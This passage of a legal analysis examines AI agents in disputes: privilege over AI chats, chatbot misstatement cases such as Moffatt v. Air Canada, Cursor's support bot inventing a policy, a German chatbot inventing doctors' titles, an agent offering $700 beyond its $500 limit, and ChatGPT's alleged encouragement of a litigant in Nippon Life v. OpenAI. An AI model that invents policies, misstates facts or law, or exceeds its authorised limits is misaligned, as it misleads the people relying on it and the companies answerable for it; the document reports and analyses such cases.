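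Smartsettle ONE kept each side's bids secret, but a language model that has both limits in its input can reveal them even if its prompt forbids it. In a safer design, the model that writes to John never receives Jane's limit. Ordinary software compares the two figures and reports only whether they overlap. But this design would miss the trade involving the lens, which depends on one mediator knowing what both parties value.

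An agent can also infer things a party never told it. Bergen and Kraus's prediction module estimated the students' preferences with a typical error (root mean square) of 0.61, compared with 0.95 for the professional mediators. A promise not to repeat what Jane said in private doesn't clearly cover a guess from the tone of her messages that she is about to give in. That guess could be as useful to John as her actual limit.

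### Whether a court can read the chat

Parties may need to keep information out of court as well as from each other. Many legal systems restrict the use of mediation discussions as evidence, but it is uncertain whether those rules apply when no person is mediating. The Uniform Mediation Act, a model law that several American states have adopted, defines a mediator as an "individual", which normally means a human. If an agent-led chat isn't a mediation under such a law, the parties lose its special protection. General rules on settlement talks would still keep many offers out of evidence. The parties can also agree to confidentiality by contract, though this won't stop a prosecutor from using the discussions as evidence.

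In 2026, courts began to rule on the related question of whether privilege covers a person's own chats with an AI. Privilege lets people withhold certain communications, especially those between client and lawyer, from their opponents and the court.

Bradley Heppner, an American executive facing fraud charges, used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on his defence strategy, although his lawyers had not asked him to. Federal agents seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) held that attorney–client privilege did not protect them. Claude is not a lawyer, and Heppner could not expect confidentiality because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on users' text and disclose it to third parties. Rakoff also found that Heppner had not used Claude to obtain legal advice, though he thought this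 was perhaps a closer question.

Heppner also relied on the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff rejected this argument because Heppner's lawyers had not directed the work and the documents did not disclose their strategy. He left open whether privilege might have applied if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude.

Other federal courts don't have to follow this decision, and two have been more protective. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan magistrate judge protected a self-represented plaintiff's AI-assisted material, writing that AI programs "are tools, not persons", according to Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes*. That ruling covered only work product and did not address attorney–client privilege, according to McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026). Mintz's *Three Courts, No Consensus* (2026)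 groups *Morgan v. V2X*, from the federal court in Colorado, with *Warner*.

Commentators disagree too. Bridget Mary McCormack and Shlomo Klapper argue that *Heppner* is wrong because the machine isn't the person's interlocutor, while the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the decision. A mediating agent looks much more like an interlocutor than a tool because it writes to both the user and the user's opponent. This is true whichever side is right about a chatbot that someone uses alone. *Warner* would therefore help Jane more if she drafted her complaint with a chatbot at home than if she confided in the platform's agent. Neither *Heppner* nor *Warner* involved a mediation.

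The British Upper Tribunal's ruling in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), where "UK" stands for an anonymous appellant, is mainly about lawyers who cited cases that don't exist. One adviser mentioned that he had also put client emails and Home Office decision letters into ChatGPT. The tribunal observed that doing so places the text in the public domain, breaches confidentiality and waives privilege, while closed tools such as Microsoft Copilot avoid these risks.

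The remark about the public domain goes too far if taken literally, because strangers can't look up what someone has typed into ChatGPT. According to a commentary on Mondaq, it isn't clear what arguments the tribunal heard on this issue, and courts are likely to return to it. But the Chancellor of the High Court, a senior English judge, has since expressed a similar view, saying in an April speech that privilege is unlikely to attach to exchanges with public AI models, the law firm Bates Wells reports.

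The tribunal was discussing lawyers' duties to their clients. It did not decide what a person without a lawyer risks by confiding in a mediating agent, or whether a court could order the operator to hand over its log.

Rakoff and the tribunal both gave weight to what happens to the text after the user sends it. An operator should therefore find out whether the model's developer stores the parties' messages, trains on them or may disclose them, and tell the parties before they confide anything. The operator could also delete private sessions soon after the dispute ends, which would keep John's and Jane's secrets out of later lawsuits. But if the agent misled Jane in one of those sessions, deleting it would destroy her best evidence of that.

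## When the agent speaks for one of the parties

If Jane complains to John's camera shop and the agent in the chat works for John, she can't expect it to treat her as well as it treats him. Like a human representative, it may stress the weak points in her complaint, open with a low offer and not tell her the most the shop would pay.

An agent that speaks for one party may not lie about facts that matter to the deal. The American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers draw roughly the same line as the general law on misrepresentation. They normally treat a statement about what a client would accept as bargaining, but they forbid a false statement of a material fact. So the agent can write that the shop would rather not go above $100, even if the shop is willing to, but it can't write that the carrier has confirmed the parcel arrived intact unless the carrier did.

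People usually discount what an opponent tells them, which gives them some protection they lack with a neutral party. But a company's complaint bot rarely looks like an opponent. It sits under a heading such as "Help", and customers ask it the questions they would otherwise ask an employee.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt used Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the site's chatbot answered that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page that excluded requests made after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction six days after buying the first. The airline refused, although an employee later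 admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

The tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, treated this as a case of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove five things.

| Element | The tribunal's finding |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care | It did, as a company serving a consumer |
| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The airline's own page contradicted it |
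| The airline made it negligently | It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on it | Customers have no reason to trust one part of a website less than another |
| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare |

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called that "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the website. The case became famous for the separate-entity argument, but that was Rivers's reading of the airline's position, and the airline may never have put it so boldly.

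Moffatt received CAD 812.02, made up of CAD 650.88 in damages, CAD 36.14 in interest and CAD 125 in fees. The damages seem to be CAD 20 too low because of two errors in the decision. It gives the total price of the tickets as CAD 1,630.36, but the two fares, CAD 794.98 and CAD 845.38, add up to CAD 1,640.36. It also puts one of the reduced fares CAD 10 too high.

The ruling doesn't bind any court, and Business Law Today points out that it isn't a court decision. The legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. Air Canada also defended itself badly. It relied on terms in its contract but never gave the tribunal a copy, so Rivers found the defence unproven. Kelvin Low, replying to Hedley, wondered whether the terms included a clause limiting the deal to the written contract, and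 whether such a clause would hold against a consumer. A better-prepared company might force a court to decide whether it would.

The case also provides little information about language models in particular. Air Canada didn't explain how its chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so it was probably a much simpler system. Barry Sookman (2024), a Canadian technology lawyer, sees the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

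### Cursor's invented policy

The error in Moffatt's case favoured the customer, so it came to light as soon as the airline refused to pay. Errors that favour the company can stay hidden much longer.

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding assistant made by Anysphere, found that switching between devices logged them out. One of them contacted support and got an email from "Sam", who said that Cursor allowed one device per subscription as "a core security feature", eWeek reports. Sam was an AI support bot, and no such policy existed. The exchange spread on Reddit and Hacker News, and customers cancelled their subscriptions, according to CX Network's *Chatbot hallucination at Anysphere sparks customer backlash and subscription cancellations*.

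A customer has almost no way to check a statement like this. Jane could look up a consumer statute, but only the shop knows its own policies. Sam's human name also gave users no reason to suspect they were talking to a machine.

Cursor's users shared a technical problem and had a public forum where they could discuss it. But if a shop's bot wrongly told Jane that the shop never refunds opened boxes, she would probably give up, and neither she nor the shop would discover the mistake. Court cases are therefore a poor guide to how often complaint bots mislead people, because people who wrongly believe they have no claim rarely sue.

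### Blaming the machine

A German court has since addressed the autonomy argument more thoroughly than Rivers did. Two doctors known as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick" manage a cosmetic treatment company whose website has an AI chatbot. In April 2025 someone asked the chatbot whether the doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It said they were and offered an appointment, although neither man had completed specialist training. In response to further questions, it gave them two specialist titles that don't exist.

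A consumer association sued, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against the company in May 2026. According to the judgment, available from the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities, that nobody controlled its individual answers, and that the website texts behind it contained nothing false about the two doctors.

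The court held that, even if all that was true, the company had chosen to use the chatbot and could set its limits. The evidence that it could was that the false answers stopped after the company responded to the complaint by adding an instruction to the prompt and a filter that suppressed the word *Facharzt* (specialist). Because these changes had been easy, the court thought the company should have made them before launch.

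That reasoning is a little hard on operators, since a filter is easy to write once someone has pointed out the false sentence. But the court also found that patients considering cosmetic treatment would obviously ask about qualifications. It is just as obvious that an online shop's customers would ask who pays for damage in the post.

The company also argued that people know chatbots make mistakes. The court disagreed. It found that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and added that the company would probably not have used a chatbot if its customers distrusted it. The court left open whether a company is liable when a user's leading question provokes the false answer. This question could matter in disputes, where parties often ask leading questions such as "So you agree that you owe me a full refund?"

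The court applied unfair-competition law. It ordered the company to stop making the claims or face fines of up to €250,000, and to pay €260 in warning costs. No patient had to prove a loss, and the court didn't decide what a misled patient could recover. It also allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, so the ruling was not final when the law firm CMS summarised it. Another firm, DLA Piper, sees the ruling and Moffatt as a sign that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other content on a company's site (*The emerging common law of chatbots*, 2026).

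California has barred the autonomy defence by statute since January 2026. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), known as AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it autonomously caused the plaintiff's alleged harm. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which contains the new rule, defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or show that someone else was partly at fault. For example, an airline could argue that the customer should have followed the link. The customer also still has to prove a claim such as misrepresentation, because AB 316 removes a defence without creating new liability.

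### How a chat message becomes a promise

A misrepresentation claim compensates people for what they lost by believing a false statement, while a contract claim entitles them to what the other side promised, which can be much more. Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don't Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) predicts that English courts will apply both to chatbots and reason much as the tribunal did in Moffatt, although that decision doesn't bind them.

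Whether a human employee's promise binds the company often depends on apparent authority. Suppose a manager privately tells a shop assistant not to agree to refunds above $500. If the shop has put her in a position where customers reasonably believe that she can agree to more, her promise of a $700 refund still binds the shop. The belief has to come from something the shop did, such as giving her the job of settling complaints. Her own claim to have the authority isn't enough.

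Software isn't a legal person, so it can't be an agent in this sense. A court could apply the rule by analogy, or it could treat the software as the company's tool, as the tribunal and the Hamm court did. The message would then be the company's own, and the main question would be whether a reasonable customer would read it as an offer.

Under statutes on electronic contracts, a company can form a contract even if no person there decided to make the offer. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, in force in nearly every American state, allows a person to form a contract with an "electronic agent". It also allows two such agents to form one without anyone reviewing what they did. The Act doesn't settle whether a particular chat message was an offer or what its terms were.

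### An offer of $700 from an agent with a $500 limit

In the earlier example, a customer had a $1,000 claim against a repair shop. Her walk-away value was $600, and the shop could expect to lose $800 by going to court. The shop now uses an agent that is authorized to settle for up to $500. The agent writes, "We can offer you $700 to close this case," and she replies that she accepts.

The shop probably owes her $700. She couldn't see the limit, the shop had given the agent the job of settling complaints, and $700 is a believable offer on a $1,000 claim. She also dropped her claim in return.

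Her position would be much weaker if the shop had told her before the chat that an employee must confirm anything above $500. It would also be weaker if the offer had been $70,000, because a customer can't normally hold a company to an obvious mistake. A customer who tricked the agent by typing fake instructions from the manager couldn't normally hold the company to the offer either.

A Chinese case points the other way. In June 2025 a user asked an AI app about university admissions and got a wrong campus address. When he objected, the app promised him 100,000 yuan if its answer was incorrect and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued for 9,999 yuan and lost in January 2026, and neither side appealed. According to City News Service, the court said that AI lacks legal capacity and so "cannot make legally recognized expressions of intent". Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling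 WLG explains that the promise didn't bind the provider, and that the provider wasn't liable for a false answer unless it was at fault.

Taken literally, that reasoning would also free the repair shop, but a machine's lack of legal capacity doesn't by itself release its owner. The owner of a vending machine still has to hand over the drink, and China's E-Commerce Law gives effect to contracts that businesses make through automated systems. The better distinction is that the shop had put its agent there to make offers, while the app's provider had done nothing to suggest it paid compensation for wrong addresses.

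If a court found no contract, the customer could fall back on misrepresentation, but she might get nothing from it.

| Outcome | What she can get from the shop |
|---|---|
| The offer binds the shop | $700 |
| No contract, and she can still sue | No compensation for the false offer, but she keeps a claim worth $600 |
| No contract, and her deadline passed while she waited for the money | Up to $600 for the lost claim, if she proves negligence and reliance |

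Whether the shop puts the limit in the prompt or in code doesn't change what the customer could reasonably believe, since she can see neither. It does change how likely she is to receive the $700 offer, because code can block a message that a prompt would only make less likely. But a filter that checks for numerals above 500 would miss "seven hundred" and "your full claim less $300".

A safer arrangement lets the agent discuss money but allows offers only on a separate form, which ordinary software fills in, with offers capped at $500. If the shop tells customers that only offers on the form are binding, a mistaken $700 offer in the chat is much less likely to bind it. A hidden filter that fails would not release the shop from the offer, but it could help show that the shop had taken reasonable care. The Hamm judgment suggests that leaving out a filter that was easy to add would count against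 the shop.

The agent's mistake benefits both sides in this example, since each does better at $700 than in court. An agent that kept to the $500 limit could settle only with customers who needed the money quickly or underestimated their claims.

### Agents that collect debts

The company can also be the party asking for money. Suppose the repair shop hands an unpaid bill of $400 to a collection firm, whose voice agent phones the customer and tells her that the firm will sue next week. In the United States, the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act forbids collectors to misstate the amount or legal status of a debt, or to threaten action that they can't legally take or don't intend to take. If the firm doesn't plan to sue, the agent's statement breaks the law even if the customer owes the full $400. A language model could easily make such a threat, because threats of court action are common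 in the debt letters it was trained on.

The customer can claim up to $1,000 on top of any actual loss. The firm has a defence if the violation was an unintentional error and it had procedures reasonably designed to prevent such errors. Logs and blocked phrases would help the firm make this defence if the agent stated a wrong balance, but the defence doesn't cover a mistake about what the Act requires. The Act mainly applies to firms that collect for others, so an agent collecting the shop's own bills would usually fall under other consumer laws.

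Speech makes the operator's job harder. A second model can take a few seconds to check a written message, but the same delay on the phone is an awkward silence. The customer can't reread a call, show it to a friend or take a screenshot as Moffatt did, so proving a false threat may depend on the firm's recording. An operator also generally needs the recipient's prior consent to call with an AI-generated voice, because the Federal Communications Commission ruled in 2024 that such voices are "artificial" under the federal law on robocalls.

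### Agents for the customer, and Garfield AI

Jane could send an agent of her own to bargain with the shop. The rule that holds a shop to its agent's $700 offer would then bind her too. If she lets the agent settle and it accepts $150 when she had told it to get at least $200, she may have lost $50, unless the shop knew about her limit. Jane has only one dispute, so she can't spread such errors over hundreds as a shop can.

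Garfield AI, an English law firm, asks its client for approval before it acts. It helps people and small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000, from the first letter to the small claims trial. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised it as the first purely AI-based firm. The SRA says Garfield "is not autonomous" and takes a step only when the client has approved it. For example, its co-founder Philip Young told the Law Gazette that it drafts a letter and sends it back to the client to check.

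Named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance. The SRA also describes supervision and monitoring, with closer oversight in the launch phase, but it doesn't mention a rule requiring a solicitor to approve each document. The firm had about 15 people when it launched, including four solicitors and a barrister, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*.

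A client can check the facts well, because she knows what work she did and what the customer paid, but she is a poor check on the law. Two restrictions reduce this problem. The Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm* reports that the system can't propose case law and that Garfield has stated it gives no advice on the merits of a claim. The drawback of the second restriction is that clients have to judge for themselves whether their case is worth bringing.

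Garfield won a trial for the first time in May 2026. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance human resources consultant, used Garfield to claim £7,000 in unpaid fees from a hospitality business. The business hired solicitors and counterclaimed. Garfield's system handled most of the preparation, including disclosure and witness statements, and the firm instructed a barrister, Dominic Li, to argue the case. After a three-hour trial at Wandsworth County Court, Taquidir won the full £7,000 and defeated the counterclaim, according to Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* (2026).

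Li argued the case himself. He questioned witnesses and answered the other side in the courtroom, where nobody could have waited for the client to approve a draft. Young therefore went too far in calling it "the first trial ever won by an AI lawyer against human opposition". The case does show that largely AI-prepared documents can hold up in a contested trial, and Li called them "more than sufficient for the purposes of this trial". But Taquidir may have had a strong claim that would have won with ordinary paperwork too.

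Taquidir reportedly paid about £400, and few solicitors could take on a contested trial for that little. Neither Legal Cheek nor NDTV's *AI-Powered Law Firm Wins Court Case Against Human Attorneys* specifies whether that included Li's fee. If it didn't, such a case costs more than £400.

Garfield told Legal Cheek that it had processed more than 600 claims and recovered around £500,000, an average of about £830 per claim. It did not say how many claims failed. In Taquidir's case, the other side's lawyers had good reason to look for errors in the documents, and a judge then tested the evidence. If a debtor pays after the first letter without consulting a lawyer, no opposing lawyer or judge checks what the letter said.

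## Who answers for the statements of a neutral agent

A customer misled by a shop's own agent can usually turn to the shop. A neutral agent doesn't speak for either party, so it is less clear whom a misled party can turn to. Suppose a marketplace's neutral agent wrongly tells Jane that a buyer can never recover anything for damage in the post, and she settles her $300 claim for $50. John, the seller, didn't write the message, and the marketplace isn't a party to the settlement. Nobody at the marketplace or the model's developer read the message before Jane did.

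### Explaining, paying and being to blame

Answering for a message can mean having to explain it (accountability), having to pay for the loss it caused (liability), or being to blame for it (responsibility). These often fall on different people. An employer may have to pay for an employee's careless mistake without having done anything wrong. A court may have to explain an error to the legislature and the press even though the law protects it from paying. If John knew the sentence was false and kept quiet, he deserves some of the blame, even if Jane can never prove what he knew.

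A human mediator who approves each message can explain why she approved it, and she is to blame if she was careless. Whether she has to pay depends on her legal protection. Without a mediator, the operator has most of the duty to explain, because it has the log and the agent's instructions. The operator can establish which legal text the model received, though perhaps not why the model misread it. Blame depends on what people decided before the dispute began, such as whether to let the agent discuss the law at all. Liability is the hardest to assign, because it depends on which legal claim Jane can bring and against whom.

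### From the developer to the parties

| Who | What they control | What they can foresee | What their terms usually disclaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, default behaviour, permitted uses | That the model will sometimes misstate the law | Accuracy, and uses the developer forbids |
| Operator | The prompt, legal sources, limits, testing and log | Which legal questions its users will ask | Legal advice, accuracy, losses above a small cap |
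| Court or company that refers the case | Whether the parties use this agent, and whether they have a choice | That parties will trust a service it recommends | The operator's mistakes |
| John and Jane | What they tell the agent, and whether they sign | Little, unless they know the law | Often their right to sue the operator |

The developer has the most influence over the model but knows the least about the dispute. It can also point to its terms of use. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) alleges in a lawsuit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that OpenAI changed its terms in October 2025 to prohibit using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. If a similar term binds the marketplace, an agent that tells Jane her claim is worthless may be breaking it, and the developer can argue that it never allowed this use. That argument is weaker if the developer knows that customers ignore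 the term and keeps releasing models that readily give legal advice.

Jane never agreed to the developer's terms, so they don't bind her. However, common-law courts rarely make a company pay for a stranger's purely financial loss unless the company took on some responsibility towards them, so a developer that has never heard of Jane has a good defence.

A claim against the operator is more promising, because the operator invited Jane into the chat, called the agent neutral and chose what it could discuss. The tribunal in Moffatt v. Air Canada held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, but the airline was answering questions about its own fares. Jane would have to show that a company with no side in her dispute also owed her a duty of care.

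The operator would probably rely on a disclaimer, but courts don't always enforce disclaimers. In 1989 the House of Lords, then the highest British court, held that a surveyor's disclaimer of liability to a home buyer was unreasonable. The surveyor had valued the house for a mortgage lender and missed a dangerously unsupported chimney, and the buyer had relied on the report. The court reasoned partly that buyers of modest homes can't easily pay for a second survey, while surveyors can insure themselves. Jane can't easily pay for a second legal opinion about a $300 camera either. But a court might find it less reasonable to rely on an agent that is free and clearly labelled as fallible than on a professional's report.

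A court or company that refers parties to an agent can make the agent seem credible without knowing much about how it works. Founders who accept the mediation clause in 9to5 Docs' startup contracts, for example, don't choose the agent. The company that wrote the clause could have asked the operator for test results. If it didn't, and the agent was a bad choice, the company deserves some of the blame, though a founder may struggle to turn that into a legal claim.

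Jane also made a choice when she signed. If she was told in the chat to check the law and had an hour to do so, a court could reduce her compensation. If the agent pressed her to accept within five minutes, her failure to check counts much less against her.

Even if the operator is liable, lawsuits over small sums may give it little reason to improve the agent. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 disputes a year and misleads one party in 2% of them, and each misled party loses $250 on average. The parties lose $50,000 in total. If one in twenty misled parties recovers its loss, the operator pays $2,500. A better legal database that cost $20,000 a year and halved the errors would save the parties $25,000 but the operator only $1,250 in compensation. An operator that cared only about its legal bills wouldn't buy it.

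### Whether a mediator's immunity should cover software

The law often protects human mediators from liability for their mistakes. American courts and statutes give many mediators in court programmes immunity similar to a judge's. Private mediators more often rely on a contract in which the parties agree not to sue them, usually with an exception for deliberate wrongdoing.

In *Wagshal v. Foster* (1994), a litigant claimed that a court-appointed neutral had pushed him into a poor settlement. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., gave the neutral immunity after considering whether his work resembled a judge's, whether disappointed litigants were likely to harass him with lawsuits, and whether other safeguards made private lawsuits less necessary.

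The first test concerns the function, not who performs it. An agent therefore does reasonably well if it identifies the issues and helps the parties settle, as a human neutral does.

The risk of harassment is a weaker reason to protect an agent than to protect a human mediator. A mediator who could lose her savings because of one angry party might avoid difficult cases or stop saying anything useful. Software has no savings, and though its operator might still withdraw the service or restrict it to uninformative messages, a company can insure itself and spread the cost over thousands of disputes more easily than a single mediator can.

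Most agents would fall short on safeguards, even if they were called "mediators". A court can train its human mediators, hold them to a code of conduct and remove them from its list. The parties know their mediator's name and can complain about her. An agent could have comparable safeguards if a court approved it only after independent testing, a named employee handled complaints, and the court could suspend it.

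The best argument for extending immunity is that a court liable for the agent but not for human mediators has a financial reason to keep the humans, even if the agent misstates the law less often.

But immunity would also remove one of the few financial reasons to correct an error that the agent repeats in every similar dispute. A sensible compromise would limit an operator's liability only if the operator meets set conditions, such as independent tests, a complaints procedure and access to the log. Human mediators could face similar conditions, which would remove some of the unfairness.

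A private operator could instead copy the mediator's contract and ask the parties to waive their right to sue. Consumer law may limit such waivers. Quebec's Consumer Protection Act, for example, doesn't let a merchant use a consumer contract to exclude liability for its own acts. Jane could use that rule against a marketplace only if the marketplace counts as a merchant and has a contract with her.

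### Practising law without a licence

A regulator might try to stop the agent under the rules against unauthorized practice of law, which reserve certain legal work for licensed lawyers. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) traces the history of these rules in the United States. Some states once let almost anyone represent another person in court, while others restricted this. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a legal document signed by an unlicensed representative, describing the restriction as protection against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders." In 1917 Illinois also banned corporations from providing legal services.

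These rules fit a neutral agent poorly. The American Bar Association's dispute resolution section said in 2002 that mediation is not the practice of law, even when the mediator discusses legal issues. It added that a mediator who drafts an agreement with terms the parties didn't specify may be practising law. The Illinois Supreme Court's definition of legal practice covers "the preparation of legal instruments of all kinds" as well as advice to clients. John and Jane aren't a mediator's clients, but their settlement is a legal instrument. An agent that writes the settlement could therefore be at greater risk than one that only comments on the law in the chat.

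The remedy often doesn't fit Jane's problem either. A licensing rule can stop an unlicensed agent from giving correct advice, and the usual penalties, such as contempt of court, don't return her $250.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Nippon's lawsuit began with a settlement that Graciela Dela Torre later regretted. She had sued the insurer for ending her disability benefits. In January 2024 she accepted a payment, gave up all related claims, and agreed to a dismissal that barred her from suing again.

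A year later she asked her lawyer to reopen the case, and he told her that the release she had signed ruled this out. According to National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026), Nippon alleges that she then uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and that ChatGPT agreed. She dismissed her lawyers and filed a motion to reopen the case, which Nippon says ChatGPT drafted. The court refused, but she also brought Nippon into a second lawsuit. The insurer attributes at least 44 filings to ChatGPT's help, including one that cited an invented case, *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.*

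In March 2026 Nippon sued OpenAI in the federal court for the Northern District of Illinois. It wants $10.3 million and an end to ChatGPT's legal services, reports The Japan News' *Nippon Life Insurance’s U.S. Arm Sues OpenAI Over Legal Assistance* (2026). It makes three claims:

- **Interference with a contract.** OpenAI, through ChatGPT, intentionally caused Dela Torre to break the settlement.
- **Abuse of process.** OpenAI helped her misuse the courts.
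- **Unlicensed practice of law.** ChatGPT gave her legal advice and drafted her documents.

In May, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT is "not a 'person,' but a tool" that predicts words, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dismissal Motion Says ChatGPT Is Mere Tool, Not Attorney* (2026). It also argued that ChatGPT can't have the knowledge or intent that the claims about the contract and the court process require.

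Nippon Life Insurance Company of America replied that the defendant is OpenAI, which is responsible for its tool, and that OpenAI knew about the conversations because it monitors them. Nippon's complaint describes automated safety checks, logs and human reviewers who evaluate some of ChatGPT's answers. But OpenAI could have this monitoring system without any employee having read Dela Torre's chats or known about her settlement.

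Nippon also cited OpenAI's account of the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI described its agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal. Kalish finds this hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT only predicts words, and the description does make that claim look too simple. But the account concerns different systems, and a model pursuing a goal in a 2026 cyber test is weak evidence that OpenAI intended anyone to break a settlement in 2025.

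Nippon based its licensing claim on the older Illinois statute, which says that "no person" may practise law without a licence, rather than on the 1917 ban on corporations practising law. Kalish considers the 1917 law the obvious fit. If Nippon loses this claim, its choice of statute may be the reason, and the result would settle little about chatbots in general.

The case was still pending when Kalish wrote on 9 October 2026, and he reports no ruling on the motion to dismiss.

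A neutral agent could cause the same kind of harm. If the marketplace's agent privately told Jane that she could ignore a settlement she had already signed, John might have to defend himself in court because of a message he never saw. He could prove more easily than Nippon that the operator knew about the settlement, since the parties had signed it on the operator's platform, but he would still have to prove that the operator meant to cause the breach. A negligence claim would suit the facts better, although John might struggle to bring one because he never relied on the message.

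### The New York bill

A bill in New York began as a broad ban on professional advice from chatbots and became a narrower ban on impersonation. The original version of bill S7263, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), would have barred a chatbot from giving any response that would amount to unlicensed practice if a person gave it. It covered law and several other licensed professions. Users could have sued for their actual losses, and a company couldn't have escaped liability merely by telling them they were talking to a machine. The original version also covered government bodies that used chatbots.

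In May 2026 the New York State Senate amended the bill, with large consequences for a neutral agent.

| | Original bill | Amended bill |
|---|---|---|
| What it bans | Responses that would be unlicensed practice if a person gave them | Knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional in such a way |
| Who can enforce it | A user who suffers a loss | The attorney general |
| Money at stake | The user's actual losses, plus legal costs for wilful violations | Penalties of up to $15,000 a day |
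| Government bodies | Covered | No longer named |
| Developers that license their technology to an operator | Excluded | Excluded |

The marketplace's agent could break the original rule by telling Jane how the law applies to her camera. To break the amended version, it would also have to pass itself off as a lawyer. An agent that openly calls itself an AI mediator would probably be safe even if its statements were wrong, because New York doesn't license mediators. The amended bill might not cover a court that ran such an agent.

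The amended version leaves Jane with no claim for damages of her own, although its title still refers to "liability for damages". Gonzalez, the bill's sponsor, argued in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill* that people should be able to seek damages when a chatbot claims to be a licensed professional and gives them bad advice. But enforcement by the attorney general has an advantage in small disputes, because a daily penalty gives an operator a reason to act even when no single user has lost enough to sue.

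The bill is not law. It went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, and LegiScan's *NY S07263* lists no later action. It will lapse at the end of the year, when the two-year legislative session ends, unless both houses pass it first and the governor signs it.

A separate New York bill would have required generative AI systems to display a warning that their output may be inaccurate. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in November, calling it inflexible and open to constitutional challenge, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). Such a warning might make Jane check the agent's statement, but it would also give the operator an argument that she shouldn't have relied on it.

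### The order against DoNotPay

Regulators can also act against a company for what it claims about its agent. DoNotPay sold a subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, charged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer and had not employed lawyers to check the quality of its legal features (FTC, 2025).

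DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the charges. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in January 2025, requires the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company may no longer claim that its service works like a human lawyer unless it has reliable evidence, such as objective tests by qualified people. The order doesn't prohibit it from giving legal advice.

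The same principle could apply to an operator that advertises its agent as "neutral" or "as good as a human mediator". The operator would need evidence for the claim, and a preference test against novices would be poor evidence that an agent matches professional mediators. But if the operator made no such claim, a false sentence in Jane's chat would be much harder to attack as deceptive advertising.

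The DoNotPay order runs for twenty years, but the FTC could end it sooner. In December 2025 the FTC set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, a company that sells AI writing tools, partly because it considered the order a burden on innovation. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* notes that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs the agency to review all its final orders. The FTC doesn't appear to have set aside the DoNotPay order. The argument for setting it aside is also weaker, because the FTC accused DoNotPay of making false claims about its own product, while it objected to Rytr's tool because of what customers might do with it.

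### Product liability and financial loss

Product liability looks attractive to Jane because the maker of a defective product can be liable without having been careless. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

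However, the directive wouldn't cover Jane's $250. It provides compensation for death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used even partly for such purposes. Its recitals, which explain how to read the rules, state that pure economic loss alone doesn't create liability under the directive. A false statement that makes someone settle for too little normally causes only that kind of loss.

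The result could be different if the agent's statement led to an injury. Suppose a tenant and a landlord are arguing over a gas heater, and the agent wrongly tells the tenant it is safe. If she is poisoned, her injury is of a kind the directive covers. She would still have to deal with a 2021 ruling under the old directive. A newspaper column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, and the EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. An AI system differs from a newspaper because the new directive names software as a product, but courts have yet to decide how much that matters when the only defect is a false sentence.

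National law can still give Jane a claim based on a contract or on the operator's carelessness, but she would usually have to prove more. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

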